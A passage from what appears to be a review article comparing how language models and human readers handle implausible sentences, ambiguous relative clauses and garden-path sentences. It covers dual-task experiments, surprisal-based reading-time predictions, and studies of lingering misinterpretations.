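Asami and Sugawara compared these answers with those of 24 versions of BERT that had 2 to 12 layers and 2 to 12 attention heads per layer. They scored each version on how often it matched people's answers, including people's mistakes. The largest scored 74.3% and one with eight layers scored 71.4%, so they concluded that a shallow network is enough for good-enough processing. However, a program that always said yes would score about 60%, because yes was people's majority answer on about 60% of the items.

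The largest version's errors also did not closely resemble people's. On questions whose correct answer was no, it was right 43.5% of the time for passives, compared with 85.6% for people. For constructions with three nouns, such as "The boy gave the girl to the apple", it was right 7.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% for people. Further training that included 800 similar examples raised its match with people to 84.3%, so its difficulty came at least partly from gaps in its training, not from a strategy for saving effort.

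### Reading while doing arithmetic

GELP's longer sentences made people less accurate without making them rely more on plausibility. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, which Emura and Sugawara published in April 2026, adds a second task instead. They took the three-clause sentences from GELP and put pieces of sums between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". Each model met the sentences in three conditions:

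- **Single task:** the model reads the sentence without any sums and answers a question about it.
- **Noisy single task:** the sums are there, but the instructions are to ignore them.
- **Dual task:** the model solves the sums and then answers the question.

The noisy condition is the important control because its text is as cluttered as the dual task's. The sums ranged from two one-digit numbers to three 30-digit numbers. Emura and Sugawara discarded trials in which the model got a sum wrong, so no model could do well on the sentences by neglecting the arithmetic.

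They tested whether the gap between plausible and implausible sentences was larger in the dual task than in each of the other two conditions. The 14 people whose data they analysed show how the calculation works:

| | Plausible | Implausible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | 95% | 92% | 2.5 points |
| Noisy single task | 88% | 84% | 3.5 points |
| Dual task | 82% | 75% | 6.4 points |

Doing the sums widened the gap by 3.9 points compared with the single task and by 2.9 points compared with the noisy one. (The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.) Emura and Sugawara had predicted this widening, but they considered the sample too small for a statistical test.

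The seven models, all released in 2024 or 2025, fell into three groups. In four of the six constructions analysed, GPT-4o became less accurate on implausible sentences when it had to do the sums. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency, but the effect was small because their accuracy stayed near 100%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally got worse when the digits were present, and having to solve the sums made no clear further difference.

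A wrong answer does not always mean that a model has chosen the sensible interpretation. Emura and Sugawara therefore separated the questions by their correct answer. After "The cocktail blended the bartender", these are the possible patterns:

| How the model answers | Did the cocktail blend the bartender? | Did the bartender blend the cocktail? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the literal meaning | yes | no |
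| Switches to the sensible meaning | no (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
| Leans towards yes | yes | yes (wrong) |
| Leans towards no | no (wrong) | no |

In the dual task, all seven models more often denied the absurd event when the correct answer was yes. Only GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also showed a larger plausibility gap when the correct answer was no, so those three are the most likely to have switched to the sensible meaning. A bias towards yes probably added to the effect, because they made more errors on questions where the correct answer was no.

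### Correcting errors or neglecting small words

Emura and Sugawara call the shift rational inference, but they note that good-enough processing and shallow processing could also explain it and do not choose between them. The errors of GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini provide some evidence. Emura and Sugawara found that these models did worst on constructions that seem sensible if the reader ignores the function words:

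| Implausible sentence | Content words alone | Words to add or remove | Errors caused by the dual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chef sent the friend to the gift. | chef, send, friend, gift | remove "to" | Most frequent in all three models |
| The uncle bought the nephew for the toy. | uncle, buy, nephew, toy | remove "for" | Most frequent in all three models |
| The bartender was blended by the cocktail. | bartender, blend, cocktail | remove "was" and "by" | Also frequent in GPT-4o |
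| The cocktail blended the bartender. | cocktail, blend, bartender | add "was" and "by" | Less frequent |

A reader who ignores "to" will misunderstand the sentence about the chef, but so will one who infers that the writer added "to" by mistake, so the first two rows fit both explanations. The last two rows are more informative. Both sentences need two changes to become plausible, which means adding words to the active one and removing them from the passive. A noisy-channel reader suspects dropped words more readily than added ones, and so should correct the active sentence more often. GPT-4o corrected the passive more often, which suggests that it neglects function words.

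Even so, passives may be hard for models for other reasons. With the invented verb "blorked", where plausibility was little or no help, the small models that Wilson and Frank tested did worse on passives. People did not, and those who thought they had worked out what "blorked" meant did no better than the rest.

The four models that shifted as soon as the digits appeared look more like noisy-channel readers. Readers have reason to suspect more errors in a text full of stray symbols, whether or not they are also adding numbers. But the instructions explained that the digits belonged to a maths problem, so a rational reader would have no particular reason to doubt the word "to". The digits may also have made the grammar harder to follow by separating words that belong together.

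Li and Futrell's formula for shallow reading suggests a sharper test of whether readers are assuming more errors or processing sentences less deeply. Suppose, for illustration, that writers drop a "to" once in 100 sentences and add one once in 10,000. A reader who thinks all errors are ten times as common still considers a dropped word 100 times as likely as an added one. A reader who processes the sentence half as deeply uses the square roots of the original probabilities, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, so the ratio falls to 10. The preference for restoring dropped words should therefore stay the same if noise raises the assumed error rate, but shrink if arithmetic makes processing shallower.

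Emura and Sugawara's data cannot be used for this test. They excluded sentences with a missing "to" or "for" because no model reached their 80% threshold on these two constructions in the single task. But a model that sensibly restores a missing "to" also scores low, so the threshold may have removed the clearest cases of rational inference.

The dual task also differed from the other conditions in more than effort, because the models had to write out every sum before answering the question and were told to prioritize the sums over the sentence. A model that then pays less attention to the sentence may just be following instructions. Emura and Sugawara acknowledge that the result may depend on the prompt's wording and the choice of comparison, and they could not explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved differently. The study is good evidence that a second task can make some models rely more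 on plausibility, but weaker evidence that they share a human limit on working memory.

Complicated grammar can have a similar effect without any arithmetic. When Madhusudan and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet who did what, without reasoning, its accuracy on plausible sentences fell only gradually as the nesting deepened, while its accuracy on implausible ones collapsed:

| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Gap | Gap with reasoning |
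|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 6.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 17.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 34.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 32.9 points | 6.4 points |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 37.9 points | 2.7 points |

Rarer words in the implausible sentences would not easily explain why reasoning nearly removes the gap. On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, the three models tested without reasoning scored lower on plausible sentences (14.8% on average) than on implausible ones (20.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar events led the models to guess a likely consequence instead of identifying the one in the sentence.

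### When the grammar allows both readings

In all of these sentences, the grammar determines the literal meaning, and plausibility can only mislead a reader who is trying to find that meaning. Other sentences are grammatically ambiguous. In "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", either the son or the man could have the beard. The relative clause "who had a beard" attaches high if it describes the son and low if it describes the man. English speakers usually prefer low attachment. Plausibility is a legitimate guide to the meaning of such sentences, so we can ask whether models give it as much weight as people do.

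Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, changed one of the nouns to make one reading more plausible. "The son of the woman who had a beard" favours high attachment, and "the daughter of the man who had a beard" favours low. They gave 96 sets of such sentences to 65 English speakers and three models from 2024, followed by a question such as "Who had a beard?" and the two possible answers. The figures below are the rates of high attachment, some of them calculated from the rates at which people and models followed the cue:

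| | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 26.8% | 15.4% | 19.7% | 15.7% |
| Cue favours high attachment | 64.1% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 57.5% |
| Cue favours low attachment | 11.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Difference between the two cues | 52.6 points | 72.6 points | 72.1 points | 52.9 points |

Lee and colleagues describe the models as rigid and people as flexible enough to accept a bearded woman. The last row supports this for Claude and GPT-4o, whose responses shifted with the cues about 20 points more than people's did. Llama's difference was almost the same as people's.

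A Turkish experiment found the opposite. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, wrote 40 sentences like "Gazetecilerden kaçan mankenin koruması güçlüydü", meaning "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was strong". A Turkish relative clause comes before both nouns, but the choice is the same. The bodyguard could be running away, though a fashion model is more likely to. Half of the sentences favoured each reading. The 86 Turkish speakers chose between the two nouns, while Karakaş had each language model compare the probabilities of two continuations that fitted one reading or the other. These were the rates of high attachment:

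| | Cue favours low | Cue favours high | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-Turkish | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Qwen3-30B (20 of the items) | 90% | 70% | −20 points |

People's choices also correlated at 0.85 with separate ratings of how plausible each reading was. None of the changes in the models' choices was statistically significant. With only ten Qwen3 items of each kind, even a change from 3 to 7 high-attachment choices, roughly the size of the human effect, would not have been significant.

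Comparing the strength of Qwen3's preferences did show a significant effect, but in the wrong direction. Its average preference for high attachment was 5.74 nats per token stronger when the cue favoured low attachment. A nat is the natural-logarithm equivalent of a bit, so this is a factor of about 300 per token. A difference that large suggests something other than plausibility affected the continuations. The results are reasonable evidence that these models do not use the cue as people do, but they do not show that Qwen3 uses it backwards.

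### Why plausibility can seem too strong or too weak

*Missing the cues* reports that models were insensitive to plausibility in English relative clauses too, so the contrast is not simply between English and Turkish. It covers eight commercial models from the Claude 3, Claude 3.5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o families, which overlap with those that Lee and colleagues found too sensitive to plausibility.

One possible reason is that a strong initial preference can hide a cue's effect. In Karakaş's experiment, changing the cue raised the share of people's choices that were high attachment from 26% to 65%, multiplying the odds by about 5. The same change in odds would raise a model's share from 5% to only about 21%. The model would still choose low attachment about four times in five and look insensitive to the cue, even though its odds had changed as much as people's.

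*Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) reports initial preferences that vary this much. For Spanish sentences with no intended plausibility cue, GPT-4o chose high attachment 22% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 88%. In English, GPT-4o chose it less than 1% of the time, compared with 19.7% in the experiment with the bearded men. The two experiments used different sentences and instructions, so a model's preference in one test does not reliably predict its preference in another.

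Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Investigating the use of pragmatic inferences*, measured how strong the preference was as well as its direction. They compared "Melissa babysits the children of the musician who" with a version in which Melissa "detests" the children. "Detests" makes readers expect a reason, which is likely to concern the children. In earlier work with people, such verbs raised high attachment (reading "who" as the children) from 36.5% to 50.6%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

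Pan and Kehler compared the models' probabilities for "are", which fits the children, and "is", which fits the musician. All four versions of Llama 3.2, with 1 or 3 billion parameters, shifted towards "are" after "detests". The shift multiplied the odds by an estimated factor of about 1.5 to 2.1, similar in size to the human effect. But every Llama model preferred low attachment after both kinds of verb, so a test that recorded only the preferred answer would have missed the verb's effect.

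GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, did not shift reliably, so size may matter. But the effect was no larger at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and Karakaş's largest model gave the result that went in the wrong direction. Two of his three models were small, and he excluded stronger systems that he could not run. His results differ from those for Claude and GPT-4o in model size, language, strength of the cue and method all at once.

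The measured effect of plausibility may depend heavily on the method. Lee and colleagues asked "Who had a beard?" and offered "the son" and "the woman" as answers. A model could choose "the son" because beards are associated with men, without attaching the relative clause to either noun, which would exaggerate the effect of plausibility. Comparing continuations avoids this shortcut, but the result can depend on how natural each continuation is. The order of the answers also matters, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the high-attachment answer for 8.4% of the English sentences without a cue when it came first and 23.2% when it came second.

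The wording of a test sentence can also reduce the effect of context. *HLB* (2024), which compared 20 models with more than 2,000 people, lists ambiguity resolution among the areas where models differ from people. Cai and colleagues studied "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle", in which either man could have the rifle. People are more likely to think the poacher has it if the previous sentence mentions two poachers, because the rifle then helps to identify which one died. ChatGPT chose this reading 6% of the time, whether the previous sentence mentioned one poacher or two. But "dangerous" may already identify the poacher, which would make the rifle less useful for telling the two apart.

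When Cai and colleagues tested Vicuna without the word "dangerous", the number of poachers still made little difference to its answers. They depended much more on which question it was asked. Vicuna answered yes 97% of the time when asked whether the hunter used a rifle, and 72% when asked whether the poacher had one. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model may keep both analyses of the sentence, but a tendency to answer yes would produce the same result.

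## Garden-path sentences: can word prediction explain the difficulty?

When a sentence stays ambiguous to the end, readers can settle on either reading and carry on. In a garden-path sentence, one word rules out the reading they have probably chosen, and they slow down. A language model's surprisal also rises at that word. If it rises enough to account for the delay, garden-path difficulty may be only failed prediction. Otherwise, readers must be doing something else as well, and the leading explanation is reanalysis.

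### Converting bits into milliseconds

Surprisal is measured in bits and reading time in milliseconds, so comparing them requires a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how a quantity computed from a model relates to a human measurement. Surprisal theory assumes that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, at the same rate in easy and difficult sentences. Researchers can therefore estimate the rate from ordinary sentences and use it to predict reading times for garden-path sentences, without adjusting the prediction to fit the garden-path results.

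Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, collected the data for such a test. Their Syntactic Ambiguity Processing (SAP) Benchmark contains self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. Each person read 40 ordinary sentences mixed with 52 test sentences, with only four from each test condition because people get used to a construction they see repeatedly. The three types of garden-path sentence shared their critical words, such as "remained relatively calm", and differed in what came before.

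Huang and colleagues first modelled reading times for the ordinary sentences using each word's surprisal, length, frequency and position. Each extra bit of surprisal from the smallest version of GPT-2 added about 1.1 milliseconds to the reading time for that word and another 1.1 to the time for the next word. (Delays in self-paced reading often appear a word late.) The researchers then converted the difference in GPT-2's surprisal between the garden-path sentences and their controls into a predicted slowdown.

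In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey and colleagues give a simplified version of this calculation for sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm". Over "remained" and the two words after it, GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher than in the control, and each bit costs about 2 milliseconds:

4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms

People took more than 300 milliseconds longer to read the same three words, nearly 40 times the prediction. A word's surprisal also slightly affects reading times later in the sentence. Including these effects would raise the rate to about 3 milliseconds per bit and the prediction to 12 milliseconds, still far below the observed slowdown.

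The full calculation gives a similar result for the single word after "remained". People slowed down there by 202 milliseconds, while GPT-2 and an LSTM trained on Wikipedia each predicted about 7 milliseconds. The shortfall was smaller for sentences that cause milder difficulty, like "The girl found the lamb remained calm", where people slowed down ten times as much as predicted.

The models also failed to rank the three types by difficulty. People slowed down by 202 milliseconds in the "fed" sentences, 150 in sentences like "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm" and 64 in the "found" sentences, whereas the models predicted similar slowdowns for all three. A wrong conversion rate can't explain this, because a higher rate would multiply all three predictions by the same number. Surprisal was also only moderately good at predicting which sentences within a type were hardest. At best,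 it explained about half of the variation that any measure could have explained.

Grammatical errors slowed readers less than the two harder types of garden path did. "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately" has no grammatical analysis, but errors like this slowed readers by only 57 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers attributed the error to a misprint or their own faulty memory and kept reading, as noisy-channel inference would allow. But the same inference should make some garden paths easier, because a reader who can imagine a missing comma after "attacked" has less reason to be surprised by "remained". Adding imperfect memory to surprisal theory is therefore more likely to widen the gap than close it.

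Huang and colleagues conclude that either people's predictions differ substantially from those of models trained to predict text, or prediction accounts for less of the difficulty than many psycholinguists have assumed, or both.

### Larger models fit worse

The smallest version of GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but results on ordinary text suggest that using a better model would not solve the problem. Oh and Schuler, in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2023), tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people reading stories and eye movements from ten people reading newspaper editorials. In each family, the smallest model fitted the reading times best.

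The larger models underestimated the time people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially proper names. Oh and Schuler attribute this to the amount of text the models have seen. As a result of these underestimates, the statistical fit overestimated the time people spend on function words.

One possible explanation was that larger models had memorised the test passages. Cotterell reports that Oh and other colleagues checked this in 2025 by removing the passages from the training data, and the trend persisted. He also describes an objection from Kuribayashi and colleagues, who found that surprisal from larger models still matched human reading times well when it was derived from the middle layers instead of the last. On this view, large models contain human-like predictions at an intermediate stage, even if their final predictions are too good.

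### Reading on and going back

In self-paced reading, people cannot look back, so their key presses do not show what they would have done with the extra time. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (August 2026), Timkey and colleagues showed 368 people each SAP sentence all at once and recorded their eye movements. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. These came from models including Pythia networks with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at 19 points during training, as well as LSTMs, networks that build explicit grammatical analyses, and models that forget some of the context.

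As before, they set the conversion rates using ordinary sentences only. The table gives the difference between garden-path sentences and their controls, averaged over the three types:

| Measure | People, disambiguating word | Closest model prediction | People, next word | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when readers then move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
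| Increase in how often readers look back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time until readers get past the word when they do look back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers moved on without going back, GPT-2's surprisal came close to predicting how much they slowed down. The clearest exception was the word after "remained" in sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", where people slowed down by 33 milliseconds but GPT-2 predicted 11. Every model's surprisal fell far short of predicting how often people went back and how long they spent rereading.

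Changing the model did not improve its match to people. Larger models and those with more training predicted smaller garden-path effects, so they matched people less well. Models with explicit grammatical analyses or imperfect memory matched them no better than the rest. Timkey and colleagues also doubt that taking surprisal from other layers would close the gap. Kuribayashi and colleagues had found that early layers best predict the early stages of reading, which surprisal already explains here, and that late layers best predict the later stages.

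Another calculation shows how far surprisal is from explaining the rereading. The most generous conversion rate was 12.4 milliseconds per bit. Timkey and colleagues took 419 milliseconds as a low estimate of the extra time at the word after the disambiguating one. To predict that much, a model's surprisal would have to differ between the two versions by

419 ms ÷ 12.4 ms per bit ≈ 34 bits

The word would have to be about 17 billion times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in the control. But the model with this conversion rate assigned no word in the test sentences a surprisal above 25 bits. Even if a word were certain in the control and had a surprisal of 25 bits in the garden-path sentence, the predicted slowdown would be only 310 milliseconds.

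These calculations assume that every bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. Some theorists think each further bit adds more than the last, which would make very surprising words disproportionately slow to read. Timkey and colleagues therefore tested whether any monotonic function could fit the data, meaning any straight line or curve in which reading time never falls as surprisal rises.

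They sorted the disambiguating words into four groups by surprisal, then found words in the ordinary sentences with surprisal in the same range and at similar positions. When the surprisal was between 12 and 15 bits and readers looked back from the following word, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past that word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. The gap appeared across the whole surprisal range, and differences in word length and frequency did not explain it. A function of surprisal that predicts enough rereading for the garden-path sentences must predict far too much for the ordinary ones.

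This argument applies only to the surprisals that Timkey and colleagues tested. A model that assigned "remained" a much higher surprisal in garden-path sentences would put the word in a different group, and ordinary words in that group might take just as long to read.

Testing 409 sets of surprisals makes it less likely that the failure is specific to one model. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, question whether surprisals from different models should be treated as interchangeable. They compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa with people's guesses about how some 3,000 sentences would end. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but the two networks reached them differently. The probability of a word that people had suggested tended to rise gradually through Pythia's layers, while in GPT-2 it changed sharply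 at the last layer.

This does not undermine the negative result, because only the final number matters for predicting reading times. It does mean that a successful prediction would reveal little about how readers arrive at their expectations. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also found that the models agreed with people less closely on improbable words. This finding is more relevant to garden paths, because disambiguating words are improbable. They note that the weaker agreement may be partly because few people suggest any particular improbable word, which makes its probability hard to estimate.

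Timkey and colleagues conclude that prediction and reanalysis both contribute to garden-path difficulty. Most of the extra difficulty arises only on some trials, when readers fail to fit the new word into the sentence and go back. They cite a study that recorded eye movements and brain responses together. When the last word of a sentence did not fit, it always produced an N400, but a large P600 appeared only when readers looked back.

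Surprisal may match forward reading closely because it measures only how hard it is to recognise a word, or because it also includes the work of fitting the word into the sentence when that goes smoothly. Selecting trials by what readers did next also limits what we can conclude from the match. Readers who moved straight on may already have had the right analysis, or may not have noticed that anything was wrong. The estimates for individual sentences were also too imprecise to show whether surprisal predicts which sentences slow readers most.

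### Considering fewer analyses at once

A defender of surprisal could reply that people and models make different predictions because people can keep fewer analyses in mind. If readers have dropped the correct analysis by the time they reach "remained", the word should be far more surprising to them than to a model that has kept that analysis. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (May 2026) tests this explanation.

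Nobody can directly set the number of analyses that GPT-2 considers, because any grammatical analysis it performs is implicit. Timkey and colleagues instead used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict both the next word and the next step in building a grammatical analysis. The probability of a word is an average over the analyses the network is considering, weighted by how probable each analysis is:

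P(word | context) = Σ P(word | analysis, context) × P(analysis | context)

At each word, the network keeps only the most probable analyses. The number it keeps is the beam width. Timkey and colleagues used twelve widths from 1 to 1,000.

The invented example from earlier shows what they expected to happen. "Remained" had a surprisal of 6 bits in the control and 10 bits in the garden-path version, where the relative-clause analysis had a weight of 1 in 16. Suppose the mistaken analysis, in which the girl does the feeding, gives "remained" a probability of 1 in 65,536, or 16 bits. If the network drops the relative-clause analysis, only the mistaken one is left, so the surprisal rises to 16 bits and the difference from the control grows from 4 bits to 10. At 2 milliseconds per bit, that is a slowdown of only 20 milliseconds. A slowdown of 300 milliseconds would require a difference of 150 bits.

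The real networks behaved much like this. Timkey and colleagues trained 20 of them, varying the training text, the order in which the network builds phrases and the random starting point. The predicted garden-path effects were largest when the network kept between 2 and 10 analyses. They were smallest when it kept only one, because its analyses were then so poor that "remained" was a bad fit in the controls too.

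They also calculated an upper limit on the predicted slowdown. For each garden-path sentence, they took the 1,000 analyses that the widest beam kept and removed every one compatible with the correct reading, so the network was certain to be on the wrong path when it reached "remained". This increased the predicted slowdown, but it was still far below the human one in all three types of sentence. The network gives "remained" too high a probability even when the word is ungrammatical under every analysis it has left, so which analyses it keeps is only part of the problem.

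Wider beams also predicted reading times for ordinary sentences better, with little improvement beyond about 25 analyses. If people could consider only a fixed number of analyses, the same beam width should work best for both ordinary and garden-path sentences. These results show that surprisal from these networks cannot explain all the difficulty, even with a limit on the number of analyses, but they do not show that people consider many analyses at once. A narrow beam could still be useful in a two-stage theory, in which a sudden rise in surprisal makes the reader reanalyse the sentence, and a separate process determines how long that takes.

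### Counting only changes in structure

Another possibility is that surprisal measures the wrong change in the reader's beliefs. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* describes how to divide a word's surprisal into the change in beliefs about grammatical structure and the surprisal that remains after that change. In the invented example, the two parts are the 4 bits for the relative clause and the 6 bits for the choice of word.

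The proposed measure captures only the structural change. To estimate it, a parser assigns probabilities to analyses of the whole sentence, with a blank for each word still to come, much as readers in self-paced reading experiments see dashes. The measure fits garden-path reading times better than surprisal does, which supports the idea that structural change adds difficulty of its own.

By the usual measure of a change in belief, however, the structural part can never exceed the word's surprisal, so it cannot explain longer delays unless each of its bits slows reading more. The new method uses a broader family of measures, some of which give extra weight to changes in the most probable analyses. Giving more weight to syntax may not be enough. Huang and colleagues describe a 2022 study that did so, and its predicted garden-path effects grew but remained much smaller than people's.

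### Training a model on human slowdowns

All these tests used models that had learned from text. Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any language model's surprisal could match human garden-path effects, and in April 2026 they reported one that came close. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 further on the SAP sentences, adjusting the network at each step to bring the reading times predicted from its surprisals closer to people's. They estimated the rate for converting surprisal to reading time from words outside the critical region and penalised large changes to it. Without that penalty, training could improve the match by lowering surprisal elsewhere in the sentence, which raised the rate.

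They repeated the training 23 times, each time holding out one pair of sentences of each type for testing. The held-out sentences had different ambiguous verbs and different critical words from the training sentences. GPT-2 small gave the best results. This is how much of the human slowdown it predicted at the word after the disambiguating one:

| Held-out sentence type | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
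|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm. | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm. | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm. | 15% | 73% |

After fine-tuning, the predicted slowdowns for the three types also followed the human order of difficulty. Training on one type increased the predicted slowdowns for the others, so the network had learned something more general than a list of difficult sentences. After training only on the "fed" sentences, GPT-2 small's predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for the "found" sentences and from 18.1 to 48.9 milliseconds for the "attacked" sentences.

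The new surprisals also predicted reading times better on three collections of ordinary text. The network became worse at predicting the text itself, which fits Oh and Schuler's finding that models that predict text better can be less accurate at predicting reading times. Its score on BLiMP, the collection of grammatical minimal pairs, fell only from 82% to 80%.

These results refute the argument that no model's surprisal could explain garden paths because no existing model's does. They do not show that human readers predict words as the fine-tuned network does. The network was trained on total reading times, which would include any time people spent on reanalysis, so it could have learned to represent that time as surprisal.

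Yoshida and colleagues therefore checked whether their method could imitate a difficulty that most psycholinguists do not attribute to prediction. People spend longer on "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that readers must retrieve "the reporter" from further back in memory. Before fine-tuning, the models predicted the opposite. After fine-tuning on such sentences, the best model, GPT-2 large, reproduced only 22% of the human effect, and most of the models became worse at predicting reading times for ordinary text.

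This is some evidence that the method cannot fit every pattern. But the relative-clause data contained only 24 pairs of sentences, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that more training data might remove the limit. If it did, surprisal theory would be unfalsifiable in practice, because whenever one model's surprisals failed to predict reading times, a defender could train another model to match them.

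Cotterell, who proved that for any pattern of reading times a matching model exists in principle, thinks defenders of the theory cannot rely on a practical limit on fine-tuning. He compares the search for such models to two episodes in astronomy. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Cotterell thinks fine-tuning on reading times looks more like the search for Vulcan. The comparison is a little harsh, because the fine-tuned models did predict reading times for new sentences and for ordinary texts. But those successes do not independently establish that readers have the expectations the models were trained to reproduce.

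Yoshida and colleagues suggest two ways to make the theory testable. Researchers could restrict how a model may learn, for example by allowing only as much text as a person might meet, or by ruling out training on reading times. Or they could take the theory to claim that the brain represents the competing analyses and their probabilities, and look for evidence of this. The second choice would make surprisal and reanalysis competing explanations, because a reader who already has the correct analysis in mind does not need to construct it later. If surprisal only describes the problem that readers solve, both accounts could be true.

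The fine-tuned models could also be tested on rereading. Yoshida and colleagues trained and tested them only on self-paced reading, so nobody yet knows whether their surprisals predict when people look back or for how long. They may not, because in the eye-tracking study, an extra bit of surprisal in ordinary sentences added about as much to forward reading time as to the time that included rereading. If that remained true after fine-tuning, a model with enough surprisal at "remained" to predict 313 milliseconds of rereading would predict a similar delay when readers move straight on, but those readers slow down by only 17 milliseconds.

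## After a garden path: what remains of the rejected reading?

Readers who recover from a garden path do not always give up their first interpretation. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) showed students sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked "Did Bill hunt the deer?" Grammatically, the sentence does not specify what Bill hunted, but many students answered yes.

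The experiment used 42 such sentences in six versions each, mixed with 92 unambiguous ones. One group of 36 students saw the words one at a time, and another 36 read whole sentences at their own pace. This is how often they said that Bill hunted the deer:

| Sentence | Word by word | Own pace |
|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| The same, with "the deer that was brown and graceful" | 51.2% | 43.7% |
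| While Bill hunted the deer paced in the zoo. | 20.2% | 11.1% |
| The same, with the longer description | 43.7% | 31.4% |
| While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods. | 21.4% | 10.7% |
| The same, with the longer description | 31.0% | 16.3% |

The students were also confident in their wrong answers. On a scale from 1 to 4, those who read at their own pace rated their confidence at an average of about 3.2 for wrong answers to the first two versions, and between 3.1 and 3.4 for correct answers. Guessing is therefore unlikely to account for many of the errors.

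### Why people say that Bill hunted the deer

Christianson and colleagues attribute the errors to incomplete reanalysis. Readers make "the deer" the subject of "ran" but never detach it from "hunted", and settle for the result as good enough. The effect of the longer description supports this explanation, since the extra words give readers more time with the mistaken analysis before they reach "ran". When students read at their own pace, the longer description added 15 points to the error rate on the plausible garden-path sentences and less than 6 on the pheasant sentences.

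*Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Christianson's participants said the man hunted the deer about 60% of the time and that the deer ran nearly 90% of the time. These figures add up to about 150%, so readers must have been willing to say both on roughly half of the trials or more. Some readers may never revise at all, but that would leave "ran" without a subject and so would not explain why readers said both.

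Those readers may not have built the correct structure properly, or they may have built it but kept the old one as well. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) used eye-tracking to distinguish these possibilities in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, and they attribute the misreadings to competition between the two structures.

Readers may also have inferred that a man hunting near a deer is hunting that deer. The strictly accurate answer is "not necessarily". The pheasant sentences are a poor control for this inference because they give the man something else to hunt. "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" is a better control because it invites the same inference without a garden path. Christianson and colleagues used sentences like it in a later experiment. They also tried verbs such as "dressed". In "While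 Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", the grammar means that Anna dressed herself, so "no" is the only correct answer to whether she dressed the baby.

### The same questions for language models

Li and colleagues split 24 of these sentences into five pieces and gave them to GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa. After each piece, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" "Yes" is a reasonable answer after "While the man hunted the deer", but it should become less likely at "ran". Without a comma after "hunted", all four models kept giving "yes" the higher probability to the end. With the comma, only LLaMA-2 switched to "no".

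All four models also correctly answered that the deer ran. These two answers resemble the human pattern, but a model that always answers yes would give them too. A constant bias cannot explain, however, why every model except RoBERTa gave more correct answers by the end of the sentence when it had a comma.

Li and colleagues also used a probe to recover a grammatical structure from the internal states of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. By the end of the sentence, the probe had moved "the deer" from "hunted" to "ran" in 17% of sentences for GPT-2 and 46% for RoBERTa. The comma raised these figures to 50% and 63%. Christianson's participants answered correctly 35% of the time without a comma and 73% with one. The similarity is suggestive at most, because the probe recovered a structure, whereas the participants answered a question. RoBERTa's own answers fitted the human data poorly.

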